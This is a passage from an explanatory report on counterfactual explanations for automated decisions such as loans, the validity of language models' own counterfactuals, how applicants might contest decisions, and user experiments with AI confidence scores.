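The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, it is 1 − s². A counterfactual that changes income to 52 and another that changes it to 53 might have a similarity of 0.9, which gives a diversity of only 0.19. One that changes income to 52 and another that changes the debt ratio to 29 might have a similarity of 0.3, which gives 0.91. A higher λ₂ produces more varied suggestions, but some of them will be further from the applicant's current values.

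The counterfactuals DiCE generates don't always change the prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that 96% to 100% of them did on three data sets about income and credit, compared with 68% to 99% on hospital triage data.

### When the top reason and the nearest change differ

In the loan example, short employment is the top indicator, yet five years in the job is the most distant of the three counterfactuals. The two calculations measure different things:

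| Feature | Difference from average | Contribution | Change that reverses the refusal | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 lower | −0.5 | 12 higher | 0.8 |
| Debt ratio | 5 higher | −0.5 | 6 lower | 1.2 |
| Years in the job | 3 fewer | −0.6 | 3 more | 1.5 |

A feature's contribution depends on how far the applicant is from the average, while the distance to a counterfactual depends on how far the applicant would have to move, compared with how much applicants usually differ. A feature that contributes nothing can therefore still give the nearest counterfactual. For example, an applicant with the average income of 50, a debt ratio of 40 and two years in the job again has a score of −0.6. The contributions are 0 for income, −1.0 for the debt ratio and −0.6 for years, but the nearest counterfactual is an income of 62, at a distance of 0.8. If the bank shows only the indicators, this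 applicant will not learn that a higher income would have been enough.

### Counterfactuals for text

Text has no columns to adjust, so the usual methods change words. One approach swaps keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and runs the model after each swap until the prediction changes. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, which converts text into table-like features. It first finds any edit that changes the prediction, then makes that edit smaller. Other methods have a language model write the new version.

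A language model's first attempt at a counterfactual often fails to change the prediction. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a loop in which one model edits the text and the model under study classifies the result. If the prediction hasn't changed, the editing model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be a confidence score, a list of important words from LIME or SHAP, or written criticism. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B edited news articles to change the topic that a smaller model assigned to them. A single prompt changed the topic for 42% of the articles, and the loop with written criticism did so for 90%. But the loop's texts were less similar to the originals, scoring 0.53 rather than 0.71 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

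### Language models' own counterfactuals

A user can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Researchers test the reply by giving the revised input to the same model in a new conversation. The counterfactual is valid if the answer changes, and minimal if no smaller revision would have changed it.

Validity can be much lower when the model is tested in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models on six data sets. On school mathematics problems, where the model had to rewrite a problem so that its answer became a given number, validity ranged from 0% to 13%. When the earlier conversation stayed visible, one Mistral model's validity rose from 0% to 86%, presumably because the target answer was in the conversation. A Llama model was asked to rewrite a problem so that the answer would be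 25, but the correct answer to its version was 22, and the model answered 26.

Minimality is harder to test because nobody can check every possible text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using small tables written out as sentences. In one task, seven models predicted from age and education whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers ran each model on all 1,920 combinations of inputs, so they knew exactly which was the smallest change that would alter its prediction. They used similar tasks for house prices and heart disease.

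| Request | Valid (income task) | Exactly minimal (all three tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a counterfactual | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Give the smallest possible one | 36.3% | 14.9% |

When the models weren't asked for a small change, they tended to change more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, and 46% of its answers were the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Those answers are valid, but they reveal almost nothing about the point at which the model's prediction changes. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction. This is worse for a user, who would get a plausible figure that doesn't work.

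Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Unstable predictions weren't the cause, since 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals from one model stayed invalid across 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic wasn't the cause either, at least for o3, which picked the closest of four candidates every time in a separate test. The researchers also read 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model and found no attempt to predict the model's own answer. Telling the model to make that prediction raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

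A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and sentence pairs, and found that larger models did better. On film reviews with the basic prompt, validity rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 94% for the largest Qwen model. Across the whole study, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. When the largest Qwen model had to list the important words first and change only those, its edits became smaller but validity fell to 83%, a milder version of the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found. They, however, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The studies may differ because reversing a review takes only a few obvious word swaps, whereas a minimal change requires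 knowing exactly where the answer switches. Both used models from 2024 and 2025, so their results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

Models that answer questions correctly can still fail to produce valid counterfactuals. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked for a small, realistic change that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. One DeepSeek model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for just 10.0%. Among the failures, 57.3% did not change the correct answer and 26.0% made too large a change. In one success, a patient's weight went from 50 kg to 100 kg, which raised the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. An automated judge rated that change realistic,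 but no clinician checked the judge's ratings, so the true success rate could be lower or higher.

Training may make a model's explanations more faithful. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about a man who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change his apparent motive from helping to taking credit. They rewarded the model for mentioning the inserted word in its explanation only when that word had changed the answer. The correlation between the words that mattered and the words the model mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. This is easier than writing a counterfactual, since the model has to recognise that a word mattered but not work out how large a change would be enough to change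 the answer.

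## Whether a counterfactual can show that a decision was wrong

A counterfactual can tell an applicant that the bank's model would have approved them with a debt ratio of 29. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to argue from this information that the bank made a mistake. Researchers disagree about how much a counterfactual helps with that argument.

### The hopeful case

Wachter and colleagues point out that an institution may hold tens of thousands of records about a person. European law lets people correct inaccurate data, but a person may not know which records a decision depended on. When a counterfactual mentions income, a refused applicant knows to check the income record and can contest the refusal if that record is wrong or incomplete, without understanding why the model uses income. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals don't supply the statistical evidence needed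 to assess a model for racial bias.

Challenging only wrong data would miss cases where a model draws a bad conclusion from accurate data. Explanations might expose those cases too, if people compare them with what they already know. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses this idea. One example is a model studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, which predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data did have a lower risk, because they went to hospital sooner and got more intensive treatment. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that the model shouldn't treat these patients as safe. In another example, LIME showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies mainly by whether there was snow in the background.

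Selbst and Barocas have doubts about relying on intuition in this way. If the pneumonia model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma, even a doctor might not know how to interpret the link, and people value machine learning largely because it finds patterns nobody expected. Intuition also makes it easy to invent reasons. While writing the article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in the snow, and had to look it up. They suspect that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

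Both examples also concern the model as a whole. The asthma error is a good reason to fix the pneumonia model, but the model may still have made a good prediction for a patient without asthma.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues turn this last point into a set of theorems about epistemic correctness, meaning whether a decision fits the true chance of repayment for people like the applicant. The bank can get this wrong because either the model's estimate or the applicant's file is inaccurate.

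The theorems cover explanations that clash with a rule of thumb, and they assume that the rule is correct in the case at hand:

| Rule of thumb | Explanation that may clash with it | What a clash proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactual | The model makes a wrong decision for someone nearby |
| A higher income should never lower the chance of repayment | LIME | The model's estimate is off for someone nearby |
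| Certain facts are enough to justify a loan | Anchors | The model makes a wrong decision for someone nearby |

An anchor is a condition that almost guarantees the model's decision among similar cases, such as "refuse if the debt ratio is above 34". The results for LIME and Anchors hold only under extra assumptions. For example, LIME's simple formula has to fit the model closely, and even then the error it reveals may be too small to change anyone's decision.

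If the applicant and the counterfactual profile should get the same decision, but the model gives them different ones, then one of the two decisions is wrong. The wrong decision may be the one for the counterfactual profile rather than the one for the applicant.

One of the paper's counterexamples has a single feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true chance of repayment. The bank should lend above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it rises to 100% in the middle and then falls again. The first two rows of this table follow the counterexample (with the counterfactual moved from 0.25, exactly on the threshold, to 0.26), and the other two add a second applicant to the same model:

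| Profile | True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| A's counterfactual | 26% | 52% | Lend | Refuse |
| Applicant B | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Lend |
| B's counterfactual | 74% | 52% | Lend | Lend |

Both applicants are refused, with the same 40% estimate and a counterfactual 0.06 away. Both can complain that somebody almost identical would have got the loan, but only B has been treated wrongly, so the complaint doesn't show that a decision was wrong.

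The paper also gives an example from real credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, and it is hard to think of a good reason for that. The tree was right on 68% of test cases. Since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The counterfactual therefore suggests that the model is bad, but it doesn't show whether this applicant was a good risk, because the mistake could have been the approval at 1,382.

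If the rule about similar people applied, one of only two decisions would have to be wrong, which would make the applicant's case stronger than "an error somewhere nearby" suggests. But it is hard to know when the rule applies. In the loan example, the bank lends at a debt ratio of 29 and refuses at 30, and both decisions may be correct. Every threshold separates some people who are nearly the same. If the rule had no exceptions, the bank would have to treat everyone alike, because a series of small steps can link even very different applicants.

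### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that some other kinds of evidence should, by a bank's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which arises because some choices in building a model are arbitrary, such as the random number used to start training.

Suppose the bank builds 100 equally accurate models, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse. The 70 are wrong if lending is the correct decision, and the 30 are wrong if it isn't. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. The 30% is an estimate, because another 100 models might split differently.

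It is tempting to tell the refused applicant that there is at least a 30% chance the refusal was a mistake, but that doesn't follow. Imagine 1,000 applicants who each face the same split, with the bank picking a model at random for each:

| Correct decision for all 1,000 | The 700 refusals | The 300 approvals | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | All right | All wrong | 30% |
| Lend | All wrong | All right | 70% |

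The theorem holds in both rows, but in one row nobody the bank refused has a good case, and in the other everybody does. To work out the chance that one refused person has a good case, the bank would need to know how often people with a 70–30 split in the models' votes repay, and it never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Even a unanimous vote isn't proof, since all 100 models learned from the same data and may make the same mistake.

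Disagreement between models is still a good reason to review a decision. The bank would find it hard to defend a refusal that depended on a random number, unless it had reason to think its own model was better than the others. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to draw models at random, without regard to the applicant, and report how they split. Otherwise a bank could pick models that agree with its decision.

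Incorrect data gives the applicant a much more direct argument. For example, if the file lists a debt ratio of 35 and the true figure is 28, correcting it turns the refusal into an approval. The theorem behind this makes the big assumption that the model is correct, but the bank can hardly dispute that while relying on the model to refuse people. The applicant has to prove the true figure and show that it changes the result. If the true ratio were 32, the file would still be wrong, but the chance of repayment would be 43% and the refusal would stand.

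A counterfactual can expose this kind of error. An applicant whose debt ratio is 28, and who reads that 29 would have been enough, knows that something is wrong. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which Aisha is refused a mortgage because of an outdated or miscalculated debt ratio. They object that nothing ensures she will get the counterfactual that includes the ratio. In the loan example, the distance measure with deviations of 15, 5 and 2 would pick the income of 52, from which the applicant learns nothing about the debts. Showing applicants their file and asking whether it is correct is simpler and more reliable. Counterfactuals are more useful when the file is too long to check, although the error may be in a record they don't include.

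The third kind of evidence, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, consists of relevant facts that the model did not use. In their example, a student is accused of cheating because of the answers she submitted. She can produce earlier drafts, handwritten notes or a version history to show that she wrote the text herself. The accusation may be reasonable based on the answers alone but no longer reasonable once this evidence is taken into account.

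An invented example shows why the school should listen. Suppose 100 students hand in suspicious answers, of whom 80 cheated and 20 didn't, and the school accuses anyone who is more likely than not to have cheated. It therefore accuses all 100 and is wrong about 20. Now suppose 15 of the honest students and 2 of the cheats can produce a full version history. If the school clears those 17, it wrongly accuses 5 students and wrongly clears 2, making 7 mistakes instead of 20. The paper proves more generally that, with ideal probabilities, decisions that use more information are wrong no more often on average.

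In practice the school has no such table, so the student has to explain why a version history should change the school's decision, and the two end up negotiating. Some decisions are also wrong even though no evidence can show it. For example, a loan applicant with hopeless finances who is about to win the lottery would repay the loan, but can't prove that to the bank.

### When the complaint is discrimination

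All of this takes the institution's own standards for granted. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, such as that past discrimination may have shaped the data, whereas Huang and Grote put discrimination first. Counterfactuals are most useful in discrimination cases, because the applicant doesn't have to show that the prediction was wrong. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that alone may be enough to demand a new decision.

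The counterfactual doesn't have to be the nearest one. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may count as the smaller change, but Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. They doubt that anyone can sensibly compare the sizes of such different changes.

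Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. Suppose a hiring model requires 10 points, gives two points for being white and two for being a man, and scores a Black woman at 7. Changing only her race or only her sex brings her to 9, which isn't enough, but changing both brings her to 11. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. The tests also miss indirect discrimination. A model that doesn't take race as an input will give the same answer when only the applicant's race is changed, even if it relies on postcodes in a segregated city.

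Sometimes even the right counterfactual isn't enough to show that a decision was wrong. Huang and Grote discuss the real case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. His complaint depends on whether a better test result would have got him an interview. He also has to show that his illness caused the bad result and doesn't affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. The same counterfactual would be much less useful to someone whose illness had affected their work.

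The counterfactuals that help people contest a decision are usually different from those that help them get a better one later. Evidence of discrimination tends to involve race, sex or age, which people can't easily change, if at all, while recourse requires something they can change. If a tool filters out counterfactuals that change age because applicants can't become younger, it also removes the evidence that a younger applicant would have got the loan. Wrong data is an exception, since a debt ratio can be recorded wrongly and can also be reduced.

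### Enough to start a review

The theorems of Freiesleben and colleagues concern what it takes to reverse a decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contesting one, requiring only that the evidence show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review.

The example of a vegan called Yaojun illustrates the difference between a good model and a good prediction. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he can argue that his case is probably among the 5% it gets wrong.

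The counterfactual identifies the assumption Yaojun needs to challenge, and his diagnosis gives him grounds to challenge it. His argument probably isn't enough to overturn the prediction, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, but it is certainly enough for a doctor to look at his case. He also needs to know about iron, anaemia and his own disorder to make the argument, which is a lot to ask of most patients.

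Under the lower standard, the theorems are still true but matter less. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error nearby can be a starting point for a challenge, though they consider it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. Its strength depends on whether strange counterfactuals appear more often when the decision is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 60 of the wrong refusals and 90 of the right ones come with a strange counterfactual, reviewing those 150 cases will find a mistake in 40% of them, compared with 10% for cases picked at random. If strange counterfactuals are equally common in both groups, reviewing them will find mistakes no more often than random checks. Which of these is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and neither paper measures it.

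A review also has to involve something new. Wachter and colleagues describe several forms it could take, from a person who decides the case without the model to a computer that decides again. An explanation of the model's decision makes no practical difference if the person ignores the model, and the same model run again on the same file will normally give the same result. The applicant's best hope is a reviewer who can correct the file or consider other facts.

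### Who chooses the explanation

A bank that expects a challenge has a reason to choose its explanations carefully. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that giving people actionable advice makes it easier for an institution to choose, from many true counterfactuals, one that serves its own interests. In the loan example, a bank that suspected its debt records were unreliable could tell applicants about income instead. The explanation would be true, and the bank could justify the choice with a respectable distance measure that ranked income first.

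Telling an applicant what to change also implies that it is the applicant who needs to change. As Selbst and Barocas put it, this approach takes decisions as a given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who design the system to the people it affects.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanations should aim at understanding. Huang and Grote reply that such explanations may still leave out what an applicant needs to contest a decision. If race wasn't the main reason for a rejection, an explanation of the main reason wouldn't mention it. But the applicant might still have been accepted had their race been different, and that would be enough for a challenge. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants choose which counterfactuals to test.

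### What-if queries and case workers

What-if access lets a refused applicant enter different values and see what the model would have decided. Huang and Grote suggest a limited number of tries, and Freiesleben and colleagues want a similar right for people who suspect their data are wrong. Aisha could enter her real debt ratio. Behm could test his personality score and then his race, without waiting for an employer to volunteer either result. Wachter and colleagues point out that the institution would have to keep a copy of the model as it was on the day of the decision, because a later version might give a different answer.

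Something like this already exists for credit scores. Selbst and Barocas describe a simulator by the company Credit Karma, in which people can see how a new loan or credit card would affect their score. They worry that users of such tools will work out a simple rule from a few tries and get it wrong. Take the version of the loan model that subtracts an extra 1.0 from anyone with a debt ratio above 32 and less than three years in the job. The applicant starts at −1.6 and needs to reach zero:

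| What the applicant enters | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three years in the job | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Debt ratio of 32 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Both | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The bank would still refuse if the applicant made both changes together, because the extra deduction can only disappear once. An applicant who added the gains from the first two tries might wrongly expect a score of 0.9. This mistake matters less for contesting a decision than for planning, because someone who wants to know whether the correct data would have changed the decision can enter those data and see the result without working out any rule.

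But people may not know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but might not have realised that it mattered for a personality test. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient with headaches who can't say which of his habits might be causing them, while a good doctor knows what to ask. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge could help people choose their queries and turn the results into an argument. A case worker who has seen earlier challenges may also know where a model tends to go wrong. Help from case workers is probably the most useful part of the proposal for people with little education or time, and it is also the most expensive.

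Unlimited queries could expose both the bank's model and the data used to train it. If the tool showed exact probabilities, someone who knew the form of the original loan formula could recover all four of its numbers with four well-chosen queries. Real models would take many more queries, but the same approach would work, and the bank would be giving away a business secret. Answers can also reveal sensitive information about the people whose data trained the model. Privacy protections exist, but they require a limit on the number of queries, so applicants could test fewer hypotheses. A bank could reduce the risk by showing only "lend" or "refuse", which is all that Aisha needs.

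Gaming is harder to prevent. Wachter and colleagues expect single counterfactuals to give people less to exploit than full disclosure would, but each what-if query reveals more. Huang and Grote add that better-off people can usually exploit this more easily, so it could increase inequality. Additional evidence can be gamed too. If 40 of the 80 cheats in the school example learned to fake a version history, only 15 of the 55 students who produced one would be honest, and the school would have no reason to clear the group.

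König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants act on the same advice, the data change, and a bank that retrains its model may move the threshold and make its own advice invalid. A challenge to a past decision avoids this problem because the applicant is asking only that the bank apply the old model correctly.

The remaining objection is cost. Banks would have to train extra models to report disagreement, answer queries and read the evidence that applicants send in, and critics say this would hold automated decisions to a higher standard than human ones. Some of them would prefer independent bodies to check whether models are safe. Huang and Grote answer that this gives the individual no role, though they don't say how much spending is reasonable. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an institution that can't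 afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all. Their argument is strongest for showing people their own data and accepting corrections, which costs little and reveals nobody else's information. Case workers and large numbers of queries are easier to justify for a mortgage or an accusation of cheating than for a small loan that the applicant could get from another bank the same day.

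## Experiments that show users confidence scores

In theory, calibrated scores let a loan officer follow the model when it is likely to be right and decide alone when it isn't. Researchers have tested whether people use scores this way and whether their decisions improve. Most of these tests used online volunteers and simple tasks, such as recognising cities in photographs.

### More selective but no more accurate

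Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict incomes with a model's help. Each person worked through 40 cases, spread over five bands of confidence. The study presented the score as the number of times out of 10 that the model would be right. People switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final answers were no more accurate. The researchers' explanation is that people and the model found the same cases difficult, so a user who rejected a low-confidence prediction had no better answer to replace it with.

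To see how this can happen, suppose a model is right on 90% of its high-confidence cases and 60% of its low-confidence ones, with equal numbers of each. Two users are each right 70% of the time alone. Without scores, they follow the model in a random half of all cases. With scores, they follow it in 80% of the high-confidence cases and 20% of the low-confidence ones.

| User's accuracy alone | Final accuracy without scores | Final accuracy with scores |
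|---|---|---|
| 85% on high-confidence cases, 55% on low-confidence ones | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 70% on both | 72.5% | 77% |

Both users respond to the scores in the same way, but the first gains nothing because this user is even less accurate than the model on the low-confidence cases. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people ignored the scores, though the experiment's 72 participants could also have been too few to reveal a small gain.

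### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when confidence scores don't match an AI's accuracy. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer with a percentage score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average score was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

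| Average score | AI's advice adopted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

These rates can't all be shares of the same cases, so they can be compared between groups but not added across a row. Scores that were 10 points too high led people to accept more wrong advice, and scores that were 10 points too low led them to reject more right advice. Either error removed around 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI. Only 29% of the first group and 26% of the last recognised that the scores were off.

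The researchers count scores as well calibrated if their average matches the AI's accuracy, which is a weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also got feedback on 10 practice photographs and learned how accurate the AI had been overall. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but this hardly helped them. With the overconfident AI, over-reliance was 32% instead of 41%, but under-reliance was 80% instead of 73%. The gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2 points in the first experiment.

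People who were warned that the AI was overconfident trusted its predictions less, even though the predictions were just as accurate. Their average trust was 4.4, compared with 5.2 for people who used the same AI without a warning. Ideally, they would have only subtracted 10 points from each confidence score. The warning's example may partly explain this, because it described an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. The trust comparison is also weaker than the ones within each experiment, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments.

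### What "calibrated" means in a puzzle experiment

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger effect. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI's confidence appeared in words, as high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was calibrated and by only 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

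Every participant used the same system, so the comparison is between puzzles, not between a calibrated system and a miscalibrated one. The researchers called a puzzle calibrated if the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the advice was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five had advice with medium confidence.

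Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 20 of every 100 predictions it scores at 80%. If 80% counts as high, this method of sorting would class those 20 as miscalibrated. No real system could produce only "calibrated" cases unless its scores perfectly separated its correct predictions from its wrong ones. The experiment is better described as comparing helpful labels with misleading ones.

The study also had no condition in which people received the AI's advice without labels, so the 20-point difference between working alone and working with labelled advice includes the benefit of the advice itself. People in an earlier pilot got about 26% of the puzzles right, while following the AI every time would have given 50%. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, and the researchers acknowledge that differences between puzzles may have affected the result.

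The experiment gives clearer evidence of how people react to a confidence label. The researchers measured the tendency to follow wrong advice with an odds ratio, where 1 means that people gave up a right answer as often as they kept it. The ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice had high confidence and 0.14 when it had low confidence. A similar ratio for rejecting right advice was 0.53 at high confidence and 5.96 at low confidence. Low confidence therefore made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also much more likely to reject right advice.

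On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87). Their ratings differed much less between helpful and misleading labels (2.21 versus 2.09).

### Learning to correct a score

People may need more than ten practice photographs to learn how to read a miscalibrated score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds with immediate feedback. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time.

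With the standard scores, the best rule was to accept any answer above 50%. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. A fourth group saw reversed scores, so the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| AI's scores | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
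| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder to learn to use. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw them were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% of each other group.

Li and Steyvers model the learning with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

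log-odds that the user gives the AI of being right = b + w × log-odds of the AI's score

Here b is the user's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the user responds to the score. After each round, both shift slightly in the direction that would have made the last judgment more accurate. The estimated starting values were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. With those values, a user treats a score of 10% as a 29% chance of being right, 50% as 65%, and 90% as 89%. Using the reversed scores properly required a negative w. For people who failed to learn them, w ended up close to zero, so they had more or less stopped using the scores.

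The task was unusually easy to learn. The scores for right and wrong answers differed so much that a perfect user could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and users had nothing else to consider. Loan officers, by contrast, would have to wait months or years to find out whether a borrower repays.

### After a run of confident mistakes

Feedback can also make people too cautious. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game with 60 invented questions, whose answers nobody could know or look up. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence score, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then found out whether they had won. For one group, the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were wrong but had scores of 70% or more. The group's other questions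 were like those a control group saw throughout.

The group shown the confident mistakes bet an average of 5 cents and made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. On the ordinary questions, right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. The best rule was therefore to accept any answer with a score above 45%, which gives the right decision about 91% of the time, only slightly more often than the control group did.

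The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes. These are some of the results:

| Confident mistakes | Right decisions up to question 40 | Right decisions after question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 87% | 88% | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 5 | 86% | 90% | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
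| 9 | 72% | 84% | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

After five mistakes, people's decisions eventually became almost as good as the control group's, but their bets stayed low. This cost them money, because someone who is right 90% of the time wins an average of 0.8 cents for every cent bet and should bet the maximum. Three mistakes cost people slightly less than one did, so the table is better evidence of lasting harm than of how much harm each extra mistake does.

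Right answers with very low scores reduced people's winnings less than confident mistakes did. After five of them, people won 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after the confident mistakes and 5.2 in the control group. In both cases, people learn about the AI from its results, which seem to matter more than its scores. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers.

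### Exaggerating the score on purpose

Exaggerating the confidence of good advice might help people who make too little use of it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four tasks with two possible answers each. People identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level. They marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was right about 80% of the time.

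The researchers first trained a model to predict how people respond to advice. About half the time, people didn't change their answer at all. The researchers then looked for the exaggeration that would lead to the most accurate final answers, using this formula:

confidence shown = 1/(1 + e^−(α × a + β))

where a is the log-odds of the original confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. With both set to 1, a score of 60% becomes 80%, and a score of 80% becomes 92%. The exaggeration never changes which answer the AI recommends.

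In the experiment that followed, people improved more with exaggerated advice than with the original advice on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, final accuracy with exaggerated advice was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. Exaggeration helped most where the advice was most accurate. People working alone had identified 64% of the paintings correctly, and the advice was right on 90%, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped, even though exaggeration did nothing to help them spot the 10% that was wrong.

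Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. Their participants never found out whether individual answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the scores were inflated. In the betting game, where people did find out, confident mistakes caused lasting distrust. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two results, because the earlier experiment didn't study changes over time.

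Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerating confidence scores could worsen over-reliance in high-stakes work such as medicine. Inflated scores are also useless to anyone who needs a particular cut-off. A bank that should lend only at a 90% chance of repayment would approve applicants whose real chance was below 80%. If a model is so much better than its users that they should nearly always follow it, telling them so or automating the decision would be more honest.

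### Alignment in a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used their card game to measure how much decisions improve when the AI's scores align with a player's confidence. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black. The player then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change the guess.

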